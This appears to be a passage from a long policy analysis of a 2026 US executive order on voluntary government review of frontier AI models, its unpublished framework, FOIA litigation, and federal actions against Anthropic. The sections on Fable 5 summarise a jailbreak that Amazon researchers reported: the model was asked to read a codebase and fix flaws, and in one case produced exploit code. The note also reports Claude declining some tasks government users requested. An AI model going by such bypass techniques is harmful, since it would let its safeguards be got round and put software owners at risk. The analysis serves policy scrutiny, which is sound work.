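Section 3 of the order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, lays out the review. Trump gave three departments 60 days to set it up: the Treasury, the Department of War acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Department of Homeland Security acting through the director of its cybersecurity agency, CISA. They had to consult several other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of NIST. The Commerce Department, whose center had done the testing so far, was only one of those they had to consult.

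The three departments' first job was to build a classified benchmarking process to test a model's "advanced cyber capabilities." They also had to set the threshold at which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The order puts the NSA director in charge of "such a determination," a phrase with two possible meanings. Officials may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate," so a developer might learn how its own model scored, but it has no right to see that score or a rival's.

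They also had to design the voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the designation. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. The order calls for "appropriate" protections during this period, covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and the use of what the developer shares. A strict limit on use would guard against mission creep, but any such limit would be in the unpublished framework.

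Under the order, the 30 days run until the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners," though people often describe them as the period before public release, which comes later. The order sets no deadline for the designation and no limit on how long partners have the model to themselves. Two developers could therefore face different waits before public release even if officials kept to the 30-day limit for both. One might get its designation in 5 days, give the government 30 days and then spend 15 days with partners, for a total of 50. Another might wait 25 days for its designation, give the same 30 days and spend 60 with partners, for a total of 115.

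Under the order, officials can request but not dictate the length of the partner stage. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit suing to obtain the framework, says in its court filing *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) that OpenAI agreed in June, at the government's request, to limit its forthcoming models to vetted partners. De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) reports that the restricted release of one of those models, GPT-5.6, lasted two weeks.

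Developers and the government choose the trusted partners together. The stated aim is to "promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure." Elsewhere in the order, Trump lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that should get easier access to cyber defenses, including covered models where appropriate. Neither passage describes how a hospital or bank can become a trusted partner.

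The last clause of section 3 rules out reading the section as authority for a mandatory license, preclearance or permit. But the clause covers only section 3, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. Section 5 also denies companies any enforceable rights under the order. The clause did not stop the Commerce Department from using export-control powers against two Anthropic models ten days after the signing. Companies still face the threat of action under other laws, even if the review itself is voluntary.

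### The draft abandoned on May 21

Trump had nearly signed a different version twelve days earlier. The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a ceremony on May 21 but called it off about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington, according to Lawfare, a site on national security law. Trump said he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China, Fortune (2026) reported. He signed the final order without a ceremony.

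The two outlets that obtained the draft both describe a voluntary system. Gizmodo found that it emphasized its voluntary nature "pretty strongly," with government access up to 90 days before wider release. Cai (2026), in Politico's *Read Trump's unsigned AI executive order*, also reports review as much as 90 days ahead. Some other reports made the draft sound compulsory. CyberScoop called it a "90-day testing and vetting regime," and SiliconANGLE (2026) wrote that developers would submit certain models at least 90 days before release, though both also said that companies could choose whether to take part.

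The reports agree that joining was voluntary but conflict over whether the review would last "at least 90 days" or "up to 90 days" for companies that joined. The maximum is better supported, because both outlets with the document describe one. SiliconANGLE was describing a version that the White House had reportedly shared with companies two days before the ceremony, and the wording may have changed in between.

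| | Draft of May 2026 | Order of June 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Government access | Up to 90 days before wider release | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Leadership | Treasury, with support from other agencies | Treasury, War (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA) |

The cut from 90 days to 30 may be smaller than it looks, because the two periods end at different points. A model that spent 30 days with the government and 60 with trusted partners would still reach the public 90 days after review began. The change in leadership may matter more, since the NSA moved from a supporting role to sharing the lead. The draft already contained the two features that most worry critics of favoritism, a secret benchmark and an official say over partners. Frazier and Rozenshtein had objected to that combination before Trump signed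 the order.

### Rules that only briefed companies have read

On August 3 a White House official told Axios that the framework was finished but would stay private. The official said the fact that things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone." *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft.

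White House officials briefed staff from a selected group of technology companies the next day. The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a republished Bloomberg report, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among those expected to attend but doesn't confirm who did. People familiar with the meeting told Semafor that officials said they would not release the framework and that they planned a public event to promote it later that month.

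Axios' sources described some of the framework's contents, which Protect Democracy summarizes in its court filing. During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs every access, and the developer's own employees face restrictions on using it. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review. The framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source system (one whose developer keeps the parameters private) with advanced capabilities that could pose a risk to national security. It apparently doesn't define "advanced capabilities" or the risk precisely.

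That definition is broader than the order's in one way and narrower in another. The order is about cyber capabilities, whereas "a risk to national security" could also cover biological weapons, military planning or political influence. If the sources gave the wording accurately, officials widened the subject of the review in a document that the public can't read, which would be mission creep. But these are secondhand accounts of a meeting, and the classified benchmark may still test only cyber skills. The definition is narrower in that it covers only closed models, a limit that doesn't appear in the order.

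The secrecy puts companies that haven't been briefed at a disadvantage. A briefed developer can prepare the secure environment and plan its release around a month in which its own staff will have limited access to the model. Competitors that haven't been briefed don't know what joining would require, so they can't sensibly decide whether to join. Semafor reported that some in the industry worried these firms would stay out for this reason. If the government later treated their absence as a lack of cooperation, it would be penalizing them for not accepting terms they had never seen.

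In early September, more than 25 organizations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework, in a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology. Gold (2026) first reported the letter in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. The coalition argues that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the August conversations.

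Some of that exclusion may have an innocent explanation. A company with no model near the threshold has little need for a briefing, and an open-source developer has even less if the rules exempt its models. In that case, large and small developers are not comparable firms under the favoritism test. But officials have not published a criterion for the invitations, and a startup that plans to build a closed frontier model next year has as much reason to read the rules as Google does. It is unknown whether the invitations were favoritism. The order disclosed that officials would design the framework with developers, but not which ones.

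### What the lawsuit has revealed

On August 7, Protect Democracy, a group that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four agencies for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. The Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The group sued on September 1. According to its *Complaint* (2026), it wants the rules of participation, the names of participants, and the criteria for granting or withholding access, but not the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

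Allen (2026) goes further in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, the group's own account of the case, and claims that the process has no legal authority of any kind. The available evidence does not support so strong a claim. Officials can ask a company for a favor without a statute, and the order invokes the president's general powers under the Constitution and the law. The harder legal question is whether compliance is still voluntary when the request is backed by export controls.

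The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director informed Protect Democracy that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), from a small news site that covers AI incidents, describes the index that came with the letter:

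| Withheld records | Dates | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | July 31, 2026 | 7 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | May 24, 2026 | 7 |
| 28 messages telling AI developers which trusted partners officials had cleared | June 25 to September 17, 2026 | 46 |

The government is withholding the framework partly under the exemption for classified national security information. In its letter, it claims that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "grave damage to national security." This is hard to reconcile with an official's description of the framework in August as unclassified. Officials may have classified it afterward, or part of it may have been classified all along. Either way, staff at several companies have already heard what is in it. Trump's order required secrecy only for the benchmarking process.

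The draft order is dated three days after the canceled ceremony, so work on a new version resumed almost at once. It includes discussion of legal authority with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, and the government cites it as the record that explains the framework's legal basis. Officials are withholding the draft too, so a developer can't check the government's view of its own powers. As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these claims.

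### Trusted partners without public criteria

Trusted partners get a commercial advantage as well as time to repair their own systems. A software company, for example, can learn what the new model does well and plan its products accordingly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that nobody can properly assess whether an organization is eligible without established criteria.

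In the index, the government justifies withholding the partners' names partly by saying that it drew the partners from confidential customer lists it received for national security purposes. Developers therefore seem to propose their own customers, and officials then clear some or all of them. If so, the process could favor some organizations before any official chooses. A large bank that has a contract with a frontier developer would probably be on a list, but a rural hospital that doesn't buy from one probably wouldn't, even though Trump named rural hospitals in the order.

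Outsiders would be unable to tell commercial favoritism by developers from political favoritism by officials. Suppose a developer submits 100 customers and the government clears 60. The government might have refused the other 40 for good reasons, such as weak security, foreign ownership or no role in critical infrastructure, or because their chief executives had criticized the president. Without criteria, a rejected company has no standard to cite if it objects, and it may not know that the developer proposed it. In its complaint, Protect Democracy raises the possibility of "undue influence, favoritism, or other concerning criteria," but gives no example of a partner chosen for such a reason.

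Officials sent the first of the 28 messages on June 25, more than five weeks before they finished the framework. De Mooy describes the process that summer as informal, without published criteria or defined timelines, and suggests that developers probably thought resisting would hurt them more than complying. The government was therefore deciding who could use new models while it was still writing the rules for those decisions. An emergency could justify this, but the timing makes it less likely that a fixed standard governed the early choices.

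### Who sets the threshold and who applies it

The Federation of American Scientists also objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for covered models and makes the final decision about which models meet it, with no outside validation. The order's wording only partly supports this claim.

Trump told three departments to build the benchmark and determine the threshold. The next sentence of the order assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. On the most literal reading, the NSA director sets the threshold, because "determine the threshold" is the phrase just before "such a determination". On that reading, the order does not specify who applies the threshold. It provides only that developers ask "the Federal Government" whether a model qualifies.

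Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, instead reads the sentence to mean that the three agencies build the benchmark and the NSA director makes the final decision on each model. The Brennan Center also describes the agencies as jointly responsible for setting up the tests. Hickok's reading makes better sense of the scheme as a whole. Under it, the NSA helps set the standard and its director then applies it, so the roles overlap, but no single official controls both steps. The framework may settle which reading is correct.

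The NSA may do a larger share of the work in practice than on paper. According to the Brennan Center, the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials. The Treasury's main expertise is finance. The NSA probably has the most people able to design a secret test of cyberattack skills, and its partners may have trouble challenging its judgment.

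Many agencies both write and apply rules, so the overlap isn't improper in itself. Normally, though, the agency publishes the rule, and a company can challenge a bad decision in court. Suppose two models get the same score and the director designates only one. Its developer would face a month or more of delay. Even if officials told the developer its model's score, it wouldn't know that its rival had scored the same, and the order would give it no right to sue. An outside assessor might notice the mismatch, as the Federation argues.

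### Who gains from the open-weight exemption

At the August 4 briefing, officials told companies that the framework would not apply to open-weight models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that three people familiar with the policy confirmed this. The exemption spares Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which release many of their models openly, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google face review of their main products.

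The direct benefit to Chinese companies is easy to exaggerate. The scheme is voluntary, and a developer in Beijing was never likely to hand an unreleased model to the NSA. Government testers can still examine an open-weight model once it is public, as CAISI and UK AISI did with Kimi K3. But Chinese developers do gain time, because their American competitors may wait a month or more before a release. That could be worth a lot in a market where, as Bloomberg noted, Kimi K3 alone had shaken investors' confidence in the American lead.

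American companies that release open-weight models also avoid the delay, including small developers and OpenAI, which offers both open-weight and closed models. But small developers were mostly absent from the briefings, and Protect Democracy's lawyers argue that independent and open-source developers seemingly have no way to become trusted partners. A small company could therefore release its own model without review and still be among the last to learn what a rival's new model can do to its software.

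The exemption most clearly disadvantages developers that sell only closed models. Bloomberg described it as a setback for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had called for mandatory reviews of both open and closed models. Industry leaders, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had defended open-weight models against possible restrictions. Officials told companies about the exemption less than two months before Trump was due to host China's president, Xi Jinping. None of this shows that lobbying or diplomacy led to the exemption.

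On the favoritism test, the exemption has a criterion that explains the difference in treatment, but officials have stated it only in private and have given no public reason for the exemption. Exempting open models looks backward from a security standpoint, because nobody can recall an open model once it is released. Officials might answer that open models are not yet as capable as closed ones, which Dahlkamp and colleagues also report. But CAISI itself estimated in July that the best open-weight model was about four months behind an American closed model in cyber skills. If that gap held, an open-weight model would pass any fixed threshold about four months after the first closed model did, and anyone could download it without prior review.

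A more practical defense is that the government can't enforce a review of foreign open-weight models, so reviewing only American ones would drive users to Chinese alternatives. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross has said the administration wants to support American open-source AI. This is a reasonable policy, and officials could state it publicly without revealing anything about the tests.

### The case for secrecy and flexibility

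The argument for secrecy is strongest for the benchmark. Publishing a detailed test of cyberattack skills would reveal which attacks the government considers most dangerous and which it can detect. Even Hickok, a critic of the order, accepts that classification keeps adversaries from learning this. A Semafor column argues that the government's real benefit from the scheme is a head start on new offensive and defensive capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway.

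The same column offers the less flattering explanation that the government does not have much of a testing method to hide. It compares AI testing to aviation in the 1920s, when people could fly but had not yet learned to do so safely. It argues that nobody can certify a model as safe, and that publishing an immature method might give the public false confidence. That risk is a good reason to present results carefully, but a weaker reason to hide the method, because outside experts could help improve it if they could read it.

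Cairncross defends flexibility by arguing that AI changes too fast for regulation. He told a cybersecurity conference in August that a regulatory regime "would be obsolete 48 hours after" it was adopted. He was exaggerating, but models do improve faster than agencies usually write rules, and a threshold based on last year's attacks could miss this year's. But his argument is against binding rules that are slow to amend. The framework is voluntary and seven pages long, so officials could post it online and replace it whenever they liked.

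De Mooy offers a precedent for keeping only some parts secret. For decades, American export-control rules have set public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. Companies could tell whether a product needed review without learning how officials would examine it. AI is harder to handle this way because a model's measured cyber skill depends on the test and the tools testers give it, while anyone can count the bits in a key. A developer could also design a model to score just below a published threshold. These difficulties apply to the threshold, but they don't explain why officials can't publish how long a review lasts or who may become a partner.

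Flexibility also creates problems for developers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an independent regulator modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves, partly because companies complained that government reviews were ad hoc. His plan would give companies a significant say over safety reviews, which might replace official discretion with a risk of regulatory capture. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything under President Biden. He and Protect Democracy both object to the secrecy, though they disagree about how much regulation AI needs.

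### Known use since August

The government has not published any of the framework's text, and its disclosures do not name any model that has gone through the process. The best evidence that the framework has been used is the 28 messages to developers. The latest, dated September 17, shows that officials were still clearing partners for pre-release access to a covered model almost seven weeks after the framework was complete. The index gives neither the model nor the developer. It also doesn't show how many of the messages came after July 31, or whether officials followed the framework when they wrote them.

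Protect Democracy claimed in its September filings that new models were already going through the secret review. Its complaint makes the claim partly "on information and belief," a legal phrase for something a party believes but can't yet prove. The messages make the claim more plausible, but they don't link any particular release to the framework. A developer that waited longer than a competitor this autumn could not learn from public records whether the competitor had faced the same review, or any review.

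## The federal actions against Anthropic

In 2026 the US government twice used compulsory powers against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models and one of CAISI's first two testing partners. In March the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk after a contract dispute. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on its two newest models, three days after their release. Neither action was part of voluntary review, but both affect what a developer can expect if it refuses a government request.

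### The Pentagon contract

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy for government customers. That September it insisted on access to the model for "all lawful uses." These dates come from Anthropic's court petition, as summarized in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The company says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous weapons. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Anthropic held a $200 million Pentagon contract and had been the first frontier developer to put models on classified government networks.

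President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, posted on social media on February 27, 2026, that they meant to cut Anthropic out of the federal supply chain. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), a Fortune reconstruction of the June dispute, reports that the administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's models. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk" to military systems and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. No American business had received this label before. The War Department's chief information officer then gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in defense work.

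A customer that wants unrestricted use of a product can reasonably buy from someone else, so losing the contract would have been a normal consequence of Anthropic's refusal. The designation went further and affected the company's sales to other Pentagon contractors. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

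Hegseth relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and they reached opposite results.

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | August 27: struck down the designation | September 25: upheld the designation, 2–1 |
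| Retaliation claim | Accepted | Rejected |
| Status in mid-November | Permanent injunction | Designation in force, rehearing request pending |

The difference in wording explains part of the split. In California, Judge Rita Lin held that a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith was not an adversary engaged in sabotage or subversion. The other statute also covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the appeals court held that training Claude to decline certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the motive. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department could reasonably worry that a defense system might "fail to engage." Claude had declined some tasks that government users requested. But *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills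 Kramer, notes that Anthropic later resolved those problems and that the government abandoned its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment.

The courts also disagreed about motive. Lin found that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, while the appeals court majority found that the Pentagon excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that a contractor must now accept the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat." Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The California injunction remains in place, but National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA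 Designation* advises defense contractors to keep treating the designation the appeals court upheld as binding.

### A thaw and an earlier threat

Relations improved in April, when Anthropic released Mythos, a model that can find unknown software vulnerabilities and combine them into working attacks. The company consulted security agencies and limited access to 12 American technology and financial firms, which used the model to find and repair flaws in their own software. Anthropic then added about 40 software companies to this program, called Project Glasswing.

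The next expansion damaged that trust. Officials approved a list of 111 more organizations, many of them overseas, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 others, according to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan. One of those was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. Wired identified it as SK Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. SK Telecom says there is no basis for linking it with China, and a source close to Anthropic says Anthropic quickly cut off the carrier's access when asked.

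The White House told Axios that it first threatened export controls over this incident, a couple of weeks before the June directive (*They screwed us*, 2026). A source on the company's side says Anthropic revoked access without any such threat. The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Gizmodo notes that the Post's owner, Jeff Bezos, is Amazon's executive chairman, which is relevant because the Post's report makes Amazon's later warning look less decisive. But the White House's account to Axios also puts the idea of export controls before that warning.

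Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private organizations and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours testing before the launch. None of them had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

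It is less clear what the government had agreed to. Anthropic told Axios that it had "explicit approval" to release Fable 5. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said only that Anthropic had notified officials several times and they had not objected. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), multiple sources said officials had made clear the release would be the first test case for the June executive order. Officials had not yet written the order's framework, so the two sides had no common rules for handling a bypass found after release.

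### The warning from Amazon

Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 found a way around its safeguards and told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a White House call about another subject. Officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day, according to two of Fortune's sources. *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Arab News, cites a person familiar with the matter who said Jassy was among the technology leaders who raised concerns with senior officials. GeekWire credits The Information with first reporting the calls and the Wall Street Journal with further details. Jassy's role is well supported, but the sources are anonymous and Amazon would not discuss the conversations.

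Jassy's motive is harder to establish. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from a ban on Anthropic's best models. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all developers' frontier models.

At least five other companies called officials on Thursday evening or Friday morning, according to Axios. *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) reports that the White House asked the NSA to examine the problem, and that the agency concluded users could strip away Fable 5's guardrails. The administration therefore had a technical opinion from its own experts before it acted, a fact missing from Anthropic's public account.

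The two sides disagree about much of what happened on Friday, June 12. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours that morning trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the administration called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, without giving details of the threat. An official told Fox Business that the company had said its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and couldn't be reached. A source close to Anthropic denied there was a retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

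The accounts are closer on the main point, whether Anthropic refused to fix or withdraw the model. White House adviser David Sacks wrote that Amodei "refused" to "fix the jail break or de-deploy the model," in a post quoted by Business Recorder. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) cites officials who said that Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing the model, and that Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision." Anthropic's side denies that it refused to fix anything. Under a 90-minute deadline, though, asking for evidence had the same practical effect as refusing, because the model stayed online either way. The directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., and Anthropic had taken both models offline by 10 p.m.

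### How an order about foreigners affected everyone

The directive was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Anthropic. Under a 2018 statute, his department administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover civilian technology that also has military uses. Lutnick required Anthropic to apply for an individual license before exporting or transferring either model to any destination or to any "foreign person" wherever located, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties. According to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a republished Bloomberg report, he gave no reason for the restrictions. He did cite laws on technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. National Law Review describes the directive as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

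The rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, called a "deemed export," even if that person is in the United States. If a French engineer in Seattle used Fable 5, the government would count it as an export, and the same applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic cut off everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Many requests also come through other companies' software, where Anthropic may not know who typed them.

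The government did not order Anthropic to disconnect American users, but if the company had kept serving them, it would have been exposed to penalties each time a foreign national got through. Officials had also asked it a few hours earlier to remove the models altogether, which the shutdown accomplished.

It is unclear whether the law allows this. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" because the underlying powers were not designed for public AI systems that people use remotely. Reddie is more cautious in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). He finds that the powers are broad at first glance but that how they apply to AI is unsettled, because a model's parameters can stay in the United States while people around the world use it.

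### What the bypass unlocked

On June 12 Anthropic said the reported technique essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It said the model had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published 18 days later, adds that in one case the model also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

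Anthropic also reported in the later post that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities in its own tests. It said every model it tried, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. These claims are specific enough for anyone with Amazon's report to check, but Anthropic chose and ran the tests and had a strong interest in this result.

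Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, gave the clearest outside opinion. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report," and that the researchers had asked questions any normal defender would ask. Her view supports Anthropic's, but Anthropic gave her the report, and she described reading it, not testing the model. Anthropic also says CAISI researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong," but this is the company's summary of their view.

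The NSA could also be right. It considered whether users could bypass the guardrails, while Anthropic and Moussouris considered whether bypassing them gave an attacker anything new. A user might bypass the guardrails and get only help that other models already provide.

Fox Business reported that the workaround "opened the full cyber abilities" of Anthropic's more advanced model. That would be much more serious, and it would make the emergency response look far more reasonable. But the report includes no supporting test results, and its claim conflicts with Moussouris's reading of Amazon's findings.

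Anthropic argued that if the whole industry had to withdraw models over one narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop, since no developer can prevent every jailbreak. This is a good objection to demanding perfect safeguards, but a weaker one to holding Fable 5 to a stricter standard. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. A safeguard failure matters more when the model behind it is more dangerous, and officials could reasonably have taken a narrow bypass as a sign that someone might find a broader one.

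### The terms of return

On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners, including their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5 without a license. He lifted the remaining controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 was available to the public again the next day.

*US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for and address security risks, help write standards for later models, and tell the government about malicious activity. Anthropic's own list is longer. The company promised the government expanded early access to models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and its threat intelligence reports before publication. It also offered staff and a significant allocation of computing power for joint research. Anthropic calls these commitments a mix of existing work and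 new proposals.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report. By the company's own figures, this works more than 99 percent of the time, but the classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

The classifier and the jailbreak notices address the problem officials had raised. Computing power for government research has little to do with that problem. Nothing in the published terms restricts foreign users either, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was unclear what the company had changed to prevent access by foreign nationals. The most likely explanation is that officials wanted to stop the release and used export law because it was the power available to them.

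Lutnick said publicly that his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5." Less than a month earlier, the June order had disclaimed any mandatory license or preclearance for new models.

### What officials asked of OpenAI

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that in late June the government asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. OpenAI agreed, and for the first two weeks only a small set of approved customers could use it.

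| | Anthropic's Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Stage when officials intervened | Three days after public release | Before general release |
| Form | Request, then a binding order on the same day | Request |
| Access during the restriction | None | Approved customers |
| Length | About 19 days | About two weeks |

OpenAI also faced restrictions, and its delay was about as long as Anthropic's. But OpenAI could plan for a limited launch and keep some customers, while Anthropic had to withdraw a product that people were already using.

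The favoritism test applies first to June 12, when Lutnick restricted only Anthropic's models and did not state a criterion. GPT-5.5 was on the market at the time, and Jassy had just told Bessent that he was worried about all the frontier models. The next day Axios quoted an official as saying that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set, and that anything at or above that level would have to go through the administration. Anthropic's own claims about Mythos make this criterion plausible, and it could explain why the government left GPT-5.5 alone. But an anonymous official stated it after the decision, and the government had not yet set the threshold that Trump's order called for.

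The same criterion does not fully explain how officials treated GPT-5.6. If that model was below the Mythos bar, the criterion gave officials no reason to hold it back. If it was at or above the bar, the two models were comparable, and something else must explain why OpenAI received only a request. One obvious possibility is that OpenAI agreed to cooperate and Anthropic did not. Another is timing, because officials can delay a launch only before it happens. Both are sensible reasons to use a gentler method, but officials had not announced either as a rule beforehand, so it is unknown whether favoritism was involved.

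### Security, retaliation or improvisation

The case for a real security concern is stronger than Anthropic's statements suggest. One of its largest investors raised the alarm, other companies also called, and the NSA confirmed that a bypass was possible. Officials asked for a voluntary withdrawal before they issued an order. Trump approved the decision, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

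But the bypass does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards by design and only a few approved users. Concern about foreign access would explain it better. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported such a concern, though it was unclear which organization had used Mythos or how the White House knew. According to Fortune (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations with the company. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an official gave another reason, saying the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems. Each reason calls for a different remedy: repairing a safeguard, cutting off one foreign user, or giving defenders more time. A company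 whose letter gave no reasons could not know which remedy would satisfy the government.

The administration's earlier conduct toward Anthropic makes retaliation plausible. A federal judge has found that the administration unlawfully punished the company for its speech in the Pentagon dispute. In April, the White House removed a new CAISI director, reportedly over his ties to Anthropic. Sacks had also accused the company of "fear-mongering" to win favorable regulation. After the directive, an official complained to Axios that people who had wanted to give Anthropic another chance felt betrayed.

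There is also substantial evidence against retaliation. A White House official said the Pentagon fight was completely unrelated. Between the two disputes, the administration approved 111 more organizations for Mythos, which would be odd if it were trying to damage the company. It also lifted the export controls within three weeks, while the Pentagon designation remained in force. Lin's finding concerns another department's decision, and no public document links it to the June directive. The earlier quarrel could still have made officials quicker to interpret Anthropic's questions as defiance, even if nobody set out to punish the company.

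Improvisation best explains how the government acted. Trump had signed the June order only ten days earlier, and officials had no finished framework and no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Software engineers have a common scoring system for vulnerabilities, but AI developers had no equivalent. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first measure. With an agreed scale, the two sides could at least have discussed specific measures on June 12.

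The White House had threatened export controls weeks earlier, so the response was not entirely improvised, but officials still had no set standard of evidence or set amount of time for the company to reply. Sources told Axios that the government had hastily used a blunt instrument because it was struggling to keep up with the technology. The most convincing explanation on the present evidence is that officials had a real concern, made more urgent by distrust, and handled it without a working process. Internal records could change that judgment if they showed that officials knew the bypass was trivial or had ignored a similar one in a rival's model.

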